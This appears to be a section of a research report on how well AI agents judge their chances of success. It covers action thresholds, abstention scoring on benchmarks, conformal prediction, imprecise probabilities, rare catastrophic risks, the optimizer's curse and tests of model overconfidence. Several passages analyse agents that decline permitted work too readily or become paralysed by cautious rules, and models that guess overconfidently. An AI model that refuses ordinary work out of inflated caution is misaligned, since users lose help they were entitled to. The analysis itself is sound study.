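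| Agent | Stated chance | True chance | Choice | Average result | Choice once calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% | 80% | Acts | Loses 1.0 | Does nothing |
| Underconfident | 85% | 95% | Does nothing | Forgoes 0.5 | Acts |

The overconfident agent attempts a request worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, and the underconfident one turns down a request worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Calibration improves both agents' results, but it makes the overconfident agent act less and the underconfident one act more.

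Overconfidence can also lead to inaction, if the agent is too sure that nothing needs doing. Suppose the agent can pay 1 to hold a backup seat, and the traveller loses 10 if the airline cancels her flight and she has no backup. An agent that is 95% sure the flight will run calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from doing nothing, so it doesn't hold the seat. If the true probability is 80%, the expected loss is 2, and a calibrated agent would pay for the backup.

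Better discrimination can also make an agent attempt more or fewer requests, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the base-rate agent attempted nothing, while the informed agent attempted the 100 simple requests. If the threshold were 0.7, the base-rate agent would attempt all 200 requests, because it gives each an 80% chance of success, while the informed agent would still attempt only the 100 simple ones.

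### When doing nothing has a price

So far, declining a rebooking has been worth 0, because the traveller still had her evening flight. Suppose instead that doing nothing loses C. The agent should then act when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −C, which gives

p > (L − C) / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold falls as inaction gets worse:

| Loss from doing nothing | Action threshold |
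|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 |

If a storm is likely to ground the evening flight, doing nothing might be worth −4. An awkward request with a 65% chance of success is still worth −2.5, so a calibrated agent would now make the request, even though it expects to lose on average.

The threshold rises if declining leads to something good. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives a general formula that covers both cases:

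threshold = (value of declining − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

If a human travel agent would take over any request the AI agent declined, and would gain 0.5 on average, the threshold would be 9.5/10, or 0.95.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison while a language model is still working on a problem. The method estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer, and stops the attempt when that chance falls below the value of a fallback, such as passing the problem to an expert. On olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the method stopped 90% of its attempts, Phi-3 got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% under simpler stopping rules.

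People who test agents also have to decide how to score inaction. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks an agent shouldn't carry out, counts silently doing nothing as a failure because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. The paper reports that this happened in 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back. Giving full credit for silence in the same runs would raise Kimi K2.5's score on the benchmark's main measure by 24 percentage points.

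### Tests that reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0, so even a perfectly calibrated model should guess when it has only a 1% chance of being right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this incentive one part of a two-part explanation of why language models state plausible falsehoods. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday, so there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are true, by accepting any date to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. This model gives every date 1/365, so the judge rejects them all. In a test where half the statements are true, it is wrong half the time. The theorem then gives a minimum for how often the model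 states a falsehood:

falsehoods ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of right answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces the statements that the judge accepts with how often they appear in the training text. In this example δ is 0, so the model must state a false date at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. Picking a date at random gives almost exactly the same error rate.

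A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but if the training text gives dates, its δ would be 1. When calibration means matching the text that people write, a model that declines to guess is miscalibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such models can still be calibrated about whether their answers are right, and this is the calibration that matters for decisions. The model in the example could assign any date it gave only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

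Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, which reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

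To change this incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, and they tried this on four leading models from late 2025. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring rule and 0.18 when it did.

They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Under the stated penalty, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. Whether the safeguard improved scores depended on how the test valued abstaining.

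Some penalties for wrong answers never make abstaining worthwhile. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) examines a traditional scheme for multiple-choice tests, which deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with N options. This removes the expected gain from random guessing and sets the threshold for answering at a 1/N chance of being right. The most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/N, so a calibrated model never gains by abstaining. By contrast, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up answers in documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

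Ravikumar wants benchmark developers to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to publish scores for a range of thresholds. He rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, deducting a point for each error. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A system that never answered would have beaten all eight. As Ravikumar says, we can't learn anything about ability from a ranking topped by such a system, so he also wants developers to report how often each model abstains.

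Stating the payoffs helps only if models respond to them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with thresholds written into the prompt. Adding an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

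Moon then gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so they didn't need to estimate that probability, and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Better calibration alone wouldn't have made them respond to the stakes. Larger models may do better, since all four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose.

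### Bold forecasts and timid choices

People's errors about probabilities can partly cancel their errors about payoffs. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two opposite biases. They base their forecasts on their plans and on scenarios of success, instead of on how similar projects turned out, so they overrate their chances. They also consider each risk separately, ignoring the many others they will take, so they avoid gambles they should accept. How much risk they take depends on the relative strength of the two biases.

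Suppose a manager considers 100 projects, each of which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Their true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. She should accept every project with a true chance above 50%, but she is timid and accepts only those she estimates at above 70%. She also overestimates every project's chance by 15 percentage points, so she accepts those with a true chance above 55%.

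| Manager's errors | Lowest true chance she accepts | Average total from 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident and timid | 55% | 24.75 |
| Timid only | 70% | 21 |
| Overconfident only | 35% | 22.75 |
| Neither | 50% | 25 |

With both errors, she does almost as well as a manager with neither. If she becomes calibrated but stays timid, she turns down every project with a chance between 55% and 70%, and her total falls from 24.75 to 21. Calibration alone would raise her total only if she had been overrating her chances by more than 40 points. Similarly, overconfident states won the war simulation because their bias compensated for a threshold that was too high.

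The two errors don't always balance. Kahneman later described research by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, who identified optimistic chief executives by how much of their own company's stock they held and found that highly optimistic ones took excessive risks. For such executives, calibration alone would probably bring useful restraint.

A developer who corrects an agent's confidence should therefore also check its threshold for acting. If earlier training made the agent timid to make up for its overconfidence, it may do too little once its estimates are right. The investment researcher Antti Ilmanen gave his 2014 talk on Kahneman and Lovallo's paper the title *Humble Forecasts, Bold Diversification*, which suggests a remedy for overconfidence and another for timidity.

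### Judging many gambles together

The remedy for timidity is to consider gambles as a group. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) retell the economist Paul Samuelson's story of offering a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague declined, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

One bet gains $50 on average but has a 50% chance of losing money. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money overall only if at least 67 of them lose, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening.

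Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent weighs each dollar lost as heavily as 2.5 dollars gained, and is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. It values one bet at 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so it declines. Two bets together have a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The agent values the pair at 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so it accepts. The table shows how the agent requires a lower chance of winning each bet as it considers more bets together.

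| Bets considered together | Chance of losing money overall on fair tosses | Chance of winning each bet at which the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 25% | 47% |
| 10 | 17% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 35% |

The agent becomes much more willing to bet without changing its estimate of any single bet. Its threshold falls towards 33%, which is the threshold for an agent that cares only about its average winnings. An agent that already used that threshold would have no reason to change.

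People often misjudge the combined risk. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students 150 gambles that together gained $6 on average and had only a 1 in 300 chance of losing money. Just 49% accepted, and the students thought, on average, that the chance of losing money was 1 in 4. When students saw a picture of the true odds, 90% accepted. In this case, correcting people's probabilities made them far more willing to act.

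Considering choices separately can also lead to bad decisions even when people know the odds. Rabin and Bazerman describe a survey in which people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better in both cases. The survey stated every probability, so miscalibration can't explain the mistake.

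Pooling reduces risk only when the gambles are largely independent and no single loss is ruinous. A hundred bets on the same coin toss amount to one bet a hundred times the size. Rabin and Bazerman accept that a company should avoid risks that threaten its survival, since later gains can't make up for a loss that ends the business. It also matters who bears the losses. A company whose agent handles thousands of rebookings can set its gains against its losses, but a traveller who loses both seats gets nothing from other people's early arrivals.

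### Why calibration may still mean more restraint

This arithmetic is compatible with the view that calibration would make most real agents more cautious. If agents are usually overconfident about their own actions, calibrating them will usually make them act less. Even if overconfidence and underconfidence were equally common, overconfident errors could matter more when the stakes are high.

Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One agent overrates every chance by 10 points, and another underrates every chance by 10 points. The table shows how much less each agent gains per request, on average, than a calibrated agent when a success is worth 1.

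| Loss from failure | Action threshold | Shortfall from overrating | Shortfall from underrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

When failure loses 99, overrating the chance of success does 100 times as much damage as underrating it. The overconfident agent wrongly attempts every request with a chance between 89% and 99%. The underconfident agent attempts nothing, but it misses only the few requests above 99%, and most of those are barely worth attempting. If both agents were calibrated, they would attempt fewer requests in total, since the first would drop 10% of all requests and the second would add 1%.

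Some evidence suggests that language models answer too readily. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below 0, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. But the models Moon tested also scored below 0 at a threshold of 0.75, and they largely ignored the threshold even when the prompt gave them the right probability. A model with accurate estimates can therefore still score below 0 because it doesn't use them, and calibration wouldn't correct that.

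The argument from high stakes also depends on the assumption that doing nothing is fairly harmless. If failure loses 99 but doing nothing loses 98, the threshold falls to 0.01 and the last row of the table reverses. Agents that underrate their chances then fall short by 0.5, and agents that overrate them fall short by 0.005, so calibration would be valuable mainly because it made underconfident agents act.

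## Prediction intervals and rare, catastrophic risks

When a failure would be catastrophic, the right choice can depend on whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and an agent may not have the experience to tell the two apart. Some researchers therefore want agents to rely less on exact probabilities. An agent could instead identify the outcomes it can't rule out and choose the action whose worst outcome among them is least bad.

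### Choosing by the worst likely outcome

The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to turn a model's outputs into sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, called the coverage (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). The method scores each past case by how badly the true outcome fitted the model's prediction. Suppose there are 99 past cases and the user wants 90% coverage. The method finds the 90th lowest score and, for a new case, lists every outcome that would score no higher. If the new case resembles the old ones, its true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being on the list. This works even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

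Coverage alone doesn't tell an agent what to do. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, supply the missing step for an agent that wants a payoff it can rely on. In each case, the agent chooses an action and names a payoff, ν, that it promises to reach. Across all cases, the promises must satisfy

P(payoff ≥ ν) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the chance of falling short that the agent will tolerate. Within that limit, the agent wants ν to be as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that it loses nothing by working in two steps. It builds a well-chosen prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α, then takes the action whose worst payoff within the set is highest. This is called the max-min rule.

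The proof starts with the best possible action and the payoff it guarantees with probability 1 − α. The set of all outcomes in which the action pays at least that much contains the true outcome with probability 1 − α, so it is a valid prediction set. A max-min choice over this set guarantees at least as much as the original action, with the same probability. Conversely, any set with the right coverage supports such a guarantee, because the payoff can fall below the action's worst payoff over the set only if the true outcome is outside it. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prove the same result for a single case.

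Calibrated probabilities suit a different kind of agent, whose goal is the highest average payoff. Kiyani and colleagues explain that if such an agent has only a calibrated forecast to go on, it can do no better than act as if the forecast were correct.

Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.80, 2 with probability 0.15 and −100 with probability 0.05, while abstaining always pays 0. Acting is worth 8 + 0.3 − 5 = 3.3 on average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff acts. A 90% prediction set can consist of just the two good outcomes, which have a combined probability of 95%. The worse of them pays 2, so a max-min agent with this set also acts. But a 99% set has to include the disaster. The worst payoff from acting is then −100, and the agent abstains. (The theorem assumes that payoffs are never negative. Adding 100 to every payoff here would satisfy that assumption without changing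 any choice.)

A max-min agent's caution therefore depends heavily on the coverage level someone chose. With the 90% set, it ignores the disaster and would act even if the disaster had a value of −1,000,000, whereas with the 99% set it would abstain even if that value were only −1.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, call the max-min rule brittle when outcomes outside the set could be catastrophic. Their own rule finds the lowest average payoff that is consistent with the set's coverage. Written in terms of payoffs, the value of an action is

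worst payoff inside the set − α × (worst payoff inside − worst payoff outside)

and the subtraction applies only when the worst payoff outside the set is lower. With the 90% set, acting scores 2 − 0.1 × 102 = −8.2, so the agent abstains. The table shows how the rules respond as the disaster gets worse.

| Payoff in the disaster | Average payoff from acting | Highest average payoff | Max-min, 90% set | Max-min, 99% set | Wang and Dobriban, 90% set |
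|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.25 | Act | Act | Abstain | Act |
| −100 | 3.3 | Act | Act | Abstain | Abstain |
| −1,000 | −41.7 | Abstain | Act | Abstain | Abstain |

In the middle row, an agent following Wang and Dobriban's rule forgoes an action worth 3.3. The rule uses only the set and its guaranteed coverage, so the agent must allow for a 10% chance of disaster, twice the true figure, and assume that the action otherwise yields only 2. An agent with accurate probabilities and no special aversion to risk would do better to use those probabilities.

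Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on treatment decisions based on chest X-rays. With ordinary losses, an agent that trusted the model's recalibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss, but it made far more of the worst mistakes, such as leaving a sick patient untreated. They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. The max-min method's losses rose sharply as α increased, while Wang and Dobriban's rule almost eliminated the worst mistakes and had nearly the same average loss as the agent that trusted the probabilities.

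Other recent work adapts these methods to agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) applies Wang and Dobriban's approach to a sequence of decisions. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own prediction set, because the outcome may depend on what the agent does. A rebooking agent would need one set for cancelling the evening flight and another for keeping it.

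### Average coverage and the case at hand

The guarantee on a 90% prediction set is an average over cases, so the chance of being right in a particular case may be higher or lower. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to an individual patient. No method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about how the data arise.

Average coverage can be high even when prediction sets fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rebooking requests involve transit visas. An agent's prediction sets could miss the true outcome in all 10 and still reach 90% coverage overall if they contained it in 900 of the other 990.

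Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found this problem when they tested conformal prediction on 15 real datasets in which one outcome was less common than the other. In a set of card transactions, for example, only 0.17% were fraudulent. The standard method met its overall coverage target, but its coverage of the rarer outcome fell below 1% in the worst cases. Ordinary cases determined the cut-off score because they made up nearly all of the past data.

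Singh and colleagues raised coverage of the rarer outcome by an average of 61.7 percentage points by setting a separate cut-off for each outcome. They then had the system decide only when its prediction set contained exactly one outcome, and defer to a person otherwise. This lowered total losses as long as human review was cheap enough.

But separate cut-offs require examples of the rare outcome. By the ranking argument above, 99% coverage of an outcome requires at least 99 past examples of it. With fewer, the method has to include the outcome in every set. A disaster that has never happened will therefore be in every set, and a max-min agent will refuse any action that the disaster would make worse than abstaining, however unlikely the disaster is.

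Averaging across actions causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent leaves 900 bookings alone, with no harm done, and changes 100 others, half of which go badly wrong. It can truthfully promise that 95% of its decisions turn out well, but a traveller whose booking it changes has only an even chance of a good outcome. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the promise to hold separately for each action the agent takes. Their method can be too cautious near the boundary between a safe default and a specialised action that works only in easy cases, choosing the default even where the specialised action would have been fine.

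### Probabilities known only as a range

Prediction sets discard the probabilities of the outcomes they contain. An agent can keep more information by using a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities.

*Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) introduces probability ranges with two urns of black and white balls. You know that half the balls in one urn are black, and you know nothing about the mix in the other. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this, because avoiding black suggests a probability below one half and avoiding white suggests one above it. A range around one half, combined with caution, explains both choices.

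Suppose the rebooking agent knows only that a request has between an 80% and a 97% chance of success, and the threshold for acting is 90%. With a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 9 for failure, the average payoff is 10p − 9, where p is the chance of success. The payoff could be anywhere from −1.0 to 0.7, so the agent can't tell whether acting is better than doing nothing.

Under the max-min rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case average payoff over the range. That payoff is −1.0 for rebooking and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. The rule is less severe here than with prediction sets because it depends on the worst average payoff rather than the worst outcome, which is −9. The pessimistic agent that hands over to a mentor uses a version of this rule.

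The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which he first circulated in 1986. Under this rule, a person leaves the status quo only if the alternative has a higher average payoff under every probability in the range. Rebooking fails this test at 80%, so the agent again does nothing. Bewley argues that this inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He uses it to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other, since neither will bet unless the odds favor them under every probability in their own range.

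The two rules can disagree when doing nothing is also risky. Suppose a storm has between a 0% and a 40% chance of grounding the evening flight, which would lose the traveller 4, and doesn't affect the afternoon flight. Doing nothing is then worth between −1.6 and 0. The max-min agent rebooks, because the worst case for rebooking is −1.0, which is better than −1.6. Bewley's agent doesn't, because rebooking would be worse than doing nothing if the chance of grounding were 0% and the chance of success were 80%.

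The two rules can also lead to different choices when the switch is the status quo. Suppose an automatic system will make the switch unless the agent stops it. An agent that follows Bewley's rule lets the switch go ahead, because stopping it isn't better under every probability the agent considers. With no storm in the forecast, the max-min agent stops it. Bewley's rule therefore makes an agent cautious only if its designers give it a cautious default.

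A range is also harder to test than a single probability. If 85% of requests succeed, ranges of 80% to 97% and 10% to 99% were both right. Hill adds that a wide range may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a lack of evidence, and that an observer can't separate the two under the max-min rule.

### Whether cautious rules lead to paralysis

Critics say that agents with these rules would hardly ever act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports Jon Williamson's complaint that imprecise probabilities paralyse an agent's decisions by leaving it unable to compare its options. Hill describes a similar objection to the max-min rule. If you know nothing about an urn, the chance of drawing black from it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rule values a bet on black at nothing. Under the rule, you would prefer a bet on black from an urn that you know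 contains 1 black ball and 99 white ones to the same bet on the unknown urn.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects to using probability ranges in AI safety. The commenter argues that once a range is wide enough to be useful, every action looks catastrophic under the max-min rule. Requiring one option to be better under every probability rules out almost nothing when there is no status quo to fall back on. The commenter adds that nobody could find a useful action that is safe "regardless of what the world is like", and would prefer to state a single probability and say how easily new evidence would change it.

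One reply to Williamson is that the agent can't compare its options because the evidence doesn't settle which is better, and that a theory of belief should be able to represent this. This defends the ranges, but the agent still has to choose an option.

Hill's more practical answer is to widen the range as the stakes rise. For an ordinary booking, the rebooking agent might use its most trusted estimates, 91% to 94%, and go ahead. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, it would use the full range, 80% to 97%, and decline. Under the ordinary threshold formula, multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the decision. Hill's approach gives an agent a reason to be careful with large decisions without stopping it from making small ones, but someone has to decide how quickly the range should widen.

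Evidence can also narrow a range. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a plan is safe between 1% and 99%, and then makes three independent observations, each ten times as likely if the plan is safe. The bottom of its range rises to 91%. But a range from 0 to 100% would never narrow, because no observation can change a probability of 0 or 100%, and every value in between remains possible. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Designers can avoid it by starting with a narrower range, but then the agent starts by claiming to know something it may not. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that the tension between representing ignorance and deciding well goes far beyond inertia.

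Choosing one step at a time causes another problem. Suppose someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. An agent following either the max-min rule or Bewley's rule refuses each bet when it comes, even though taking both would guarantee a gain of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. An agent that knows both bets are coming can compare taking both with taking neither, much as the timid agent in the previous section refused single bets but accepted them in groups.

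Paralysis is therefore a fair objection to an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing and applies the same rule to every decision. The objection is much weaker if the agent uses wide ranges only for large, irreversible decisions, has a harmless default, and can gather evidence before acting. Its designers would want such an agent to decline an unnecessary dangerous action.

### Why rare risks are hard to check

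For rare disasters, experience does little to narrow the range. Suppose an agent has completed n independent trials without an accident. If the chance of an accident on each trial is p, a record this clean has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without an accident show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk per trial is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an accident, or about 4.7 million with one accident. The 3 in the accident-free figures comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

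The bound means that if the risk were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the risk is below 3/n. An agent may have good reasons to believe the risk is much lower, such as an understanding of how the accident could happen, but its record won't confirm that belief. If one agent puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the first expects a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without an accident and the second expects a 99.9% chance, so a clean record supports the lower estimate only slightly more than the higher one.

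The usual measures of calibration barely change when an agent misjudges a rare risk, even if the error reverses its decision. Suppose success gains 1, a disaster loses 100,000, and the true risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000. An agent that puts the risk at 1 in a million has an expected calibration error (ECE) of only about 0.0001. It expects the action to gain 0.9 on average, when the action actually loses 9.

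Even three million trials may not be enough, because the formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases ahead. A million copies of the same agent share the same blind spots, so if they all work under similar conditions, a record without failures is weaker evidence than the formula implies. A new version of the agent needs a new record. If a single failure would be irreversible, nobody can keep running trials until there are enough failures to estimate the rate, and an agent that corrects its overconfidence only after its own failures would correct it too late.

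One way around the problem is to pool forecasts about different events. If an agent gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of 10,000 mishaps, about 10 of them should happen. If 50 happen, the agent is seriously overconfident. But this tests only whether the agent's estimates are right on average. Like the base-rate agent, it could pass without knowing which mishaps are more likely.

Engineers can also divide a risk into parts. If a disaster happens only when two safeguards both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support both figures. If the failures are independent, the combined risk is one in a million. But if a shared fault, such as a power cut, disables both safeguards once in 10,000 times, the true risk is about 100 times higher, and testing the safeguards separately would probably not reveal the fault. An agent that uses this method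 has to assume the failures are independent, which is nearly as hard to check as the combined risk itself.

### The optimizer's curse

So far, the agent has judged a single plan. An agent that searches through many plans also faces the optimizer's curse, which made the agent in an earlier example overconfident about whichever of ten experiments it picked. The size of the error depends on how many options the agent compares.

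Suppose ten options are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, it overrates that option by about 1.54 on average. With 100 options the average overestimate is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

The same selection effect applies to rare risks. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. It estimates the risk correctly for 990 of them and puts the other 10 at 1 in 10,000. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only about 0.0001, but if it picks the plan that looks safest, it will always pick one of the 10 whose risk it has underestimated a hundredfold.

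The standard remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average for options of that type:

revised estimate = average + k × (raw estimate − average)

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. When the ten options are equally good, the true values don't vary, so k is 0. All ten revised estimates are then the same, and the agent no longer overrates its choice.

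If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, k is one half. The highest of ten raw estimates will then be about 2.18 above the mean on average, but that option's true value will average only 1.09 above the mean. Halving the raw estimate's distance from the mean corrects this. Choosing the highest revised estimate creates no new bias, because each revised estimate already equals the average true value of options with that raw estimate.

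Shrinkage removes the error only if the agent knows how much the true values vary and how large its own errors are. If it thought the true values had a standard deviation of 2, it would set k at 0.8 and still overrate its choice by 0.65. The agent can learn the spread of true values and the size of its errors most easily for familiar options with many recorded results. A plan that looks far better than anything it has tried may not belong to any group with a known average, and the estimate of that plan's value may also contain an unusually large error.

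A contributor to online debates about AI risk proposes a more cautious remedy for such plans. The agent would judge each plan by a lower confidence bound, a value that the plan is very likely to exceed, and would use a stricter bound when searching more plans. In the proposer's example, an agent choosing among 500,000 goals with independently uncertain values uses the 99.9999% bound. The same reasoning suggests a bound of about 95% for ten options. In the first example, that would subtract 1.64 from each estimate, slightly more than the curse adds.

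Suppose plan A reliably yields 1. Plan B yields 103 if the agent's favoured hypothesis is true, which it thinks is 99% likely, and −10,000 if a rival hypothesis is true. Plan B is worth 1.97 on average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff chooses it. But if the rival hypothesis had a probability of 1.01% instead of 1%, plan B would be worth only 0.96, less than plan A, and few agents could estimate a probability that precisely. Under the proposed remedy, the agent chooses plan A and looks for a safe experiment that uses few resources to test the rival hypothesis. If the 1% came from a lottery with known odds, there would be nothing to investigate, and the agent could only accept or decline the gamble.

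The proposer expects any AI capable enough to be dangerous to know about the optimizer's curse and guard against it by avoiding plans with a poorly understood chance of catastrophe until it finds a safe way to learn more. But knowing about the curse doesn't require this much caution. An agent that shrinks its estimates correctly has already removed the bias, so judging plans by a lower bound then gives up some average payoff for safety. It would do that only if its goals or designers made it averse to risk.

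The remedy also depends on probabilities that the agent can't check. To find a 99.9999% bound, the agent has to consider hypotheses with probabilities around one in a million and know roughly how likely they are. It could probably find one among them in which doing nothing also ends in disaster. It would then have to compare the worst cases of acting and waiting, as the max-min agent did before the storm, and it might decide to act.

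## Whether AI agents become better calibrated as they become more capable

An agent needs a good estimate of its chances of success to know when to act and when to ask. In tests published between December 2025 and November 2026, nearly every AI model overrated its work. More capable models were sometimes less overconfident, but models that were better at a kind of task weren't reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

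### Forecasts before and during a task

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in one attempt, and warned them that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend in overconfidence or discrimination (how well their estimates separated tasks they solved from tasks they failed, measured by AUROC) as they became more capable. The Claude models improved on both, although most of them still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

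The models had to answer without reasoning first, because a model that reasoned could have solved the whole task before stating its chances. Another experiment therefore used longer tasks, 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and after every action they estimated their chance of eventual success. The instructions told them they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether they solved the problem.

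Most of the models' forecasts didn't improve as they learned more about each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. They became confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

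### Learning from failure

According to the self-correction argument, capable agents will learn from a few bad experiences, and the contract experiment gave models such experiences. Each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row and could win or lose $1 on each one it accepted. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so on average a model would earn nothing by accepting all or none of them, and $4.50 by accepting only those it could solve. The models saw the result of every contract they accepted, and the prompt described past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

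More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. By the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers and making money. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot.

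The models that made more money did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their discrimination (their ability to tell which contracts they could solve) barely improved. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 contracts, and it makes $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and can solve 32 of those, it makes $14 without getting any better at ranking contracts.

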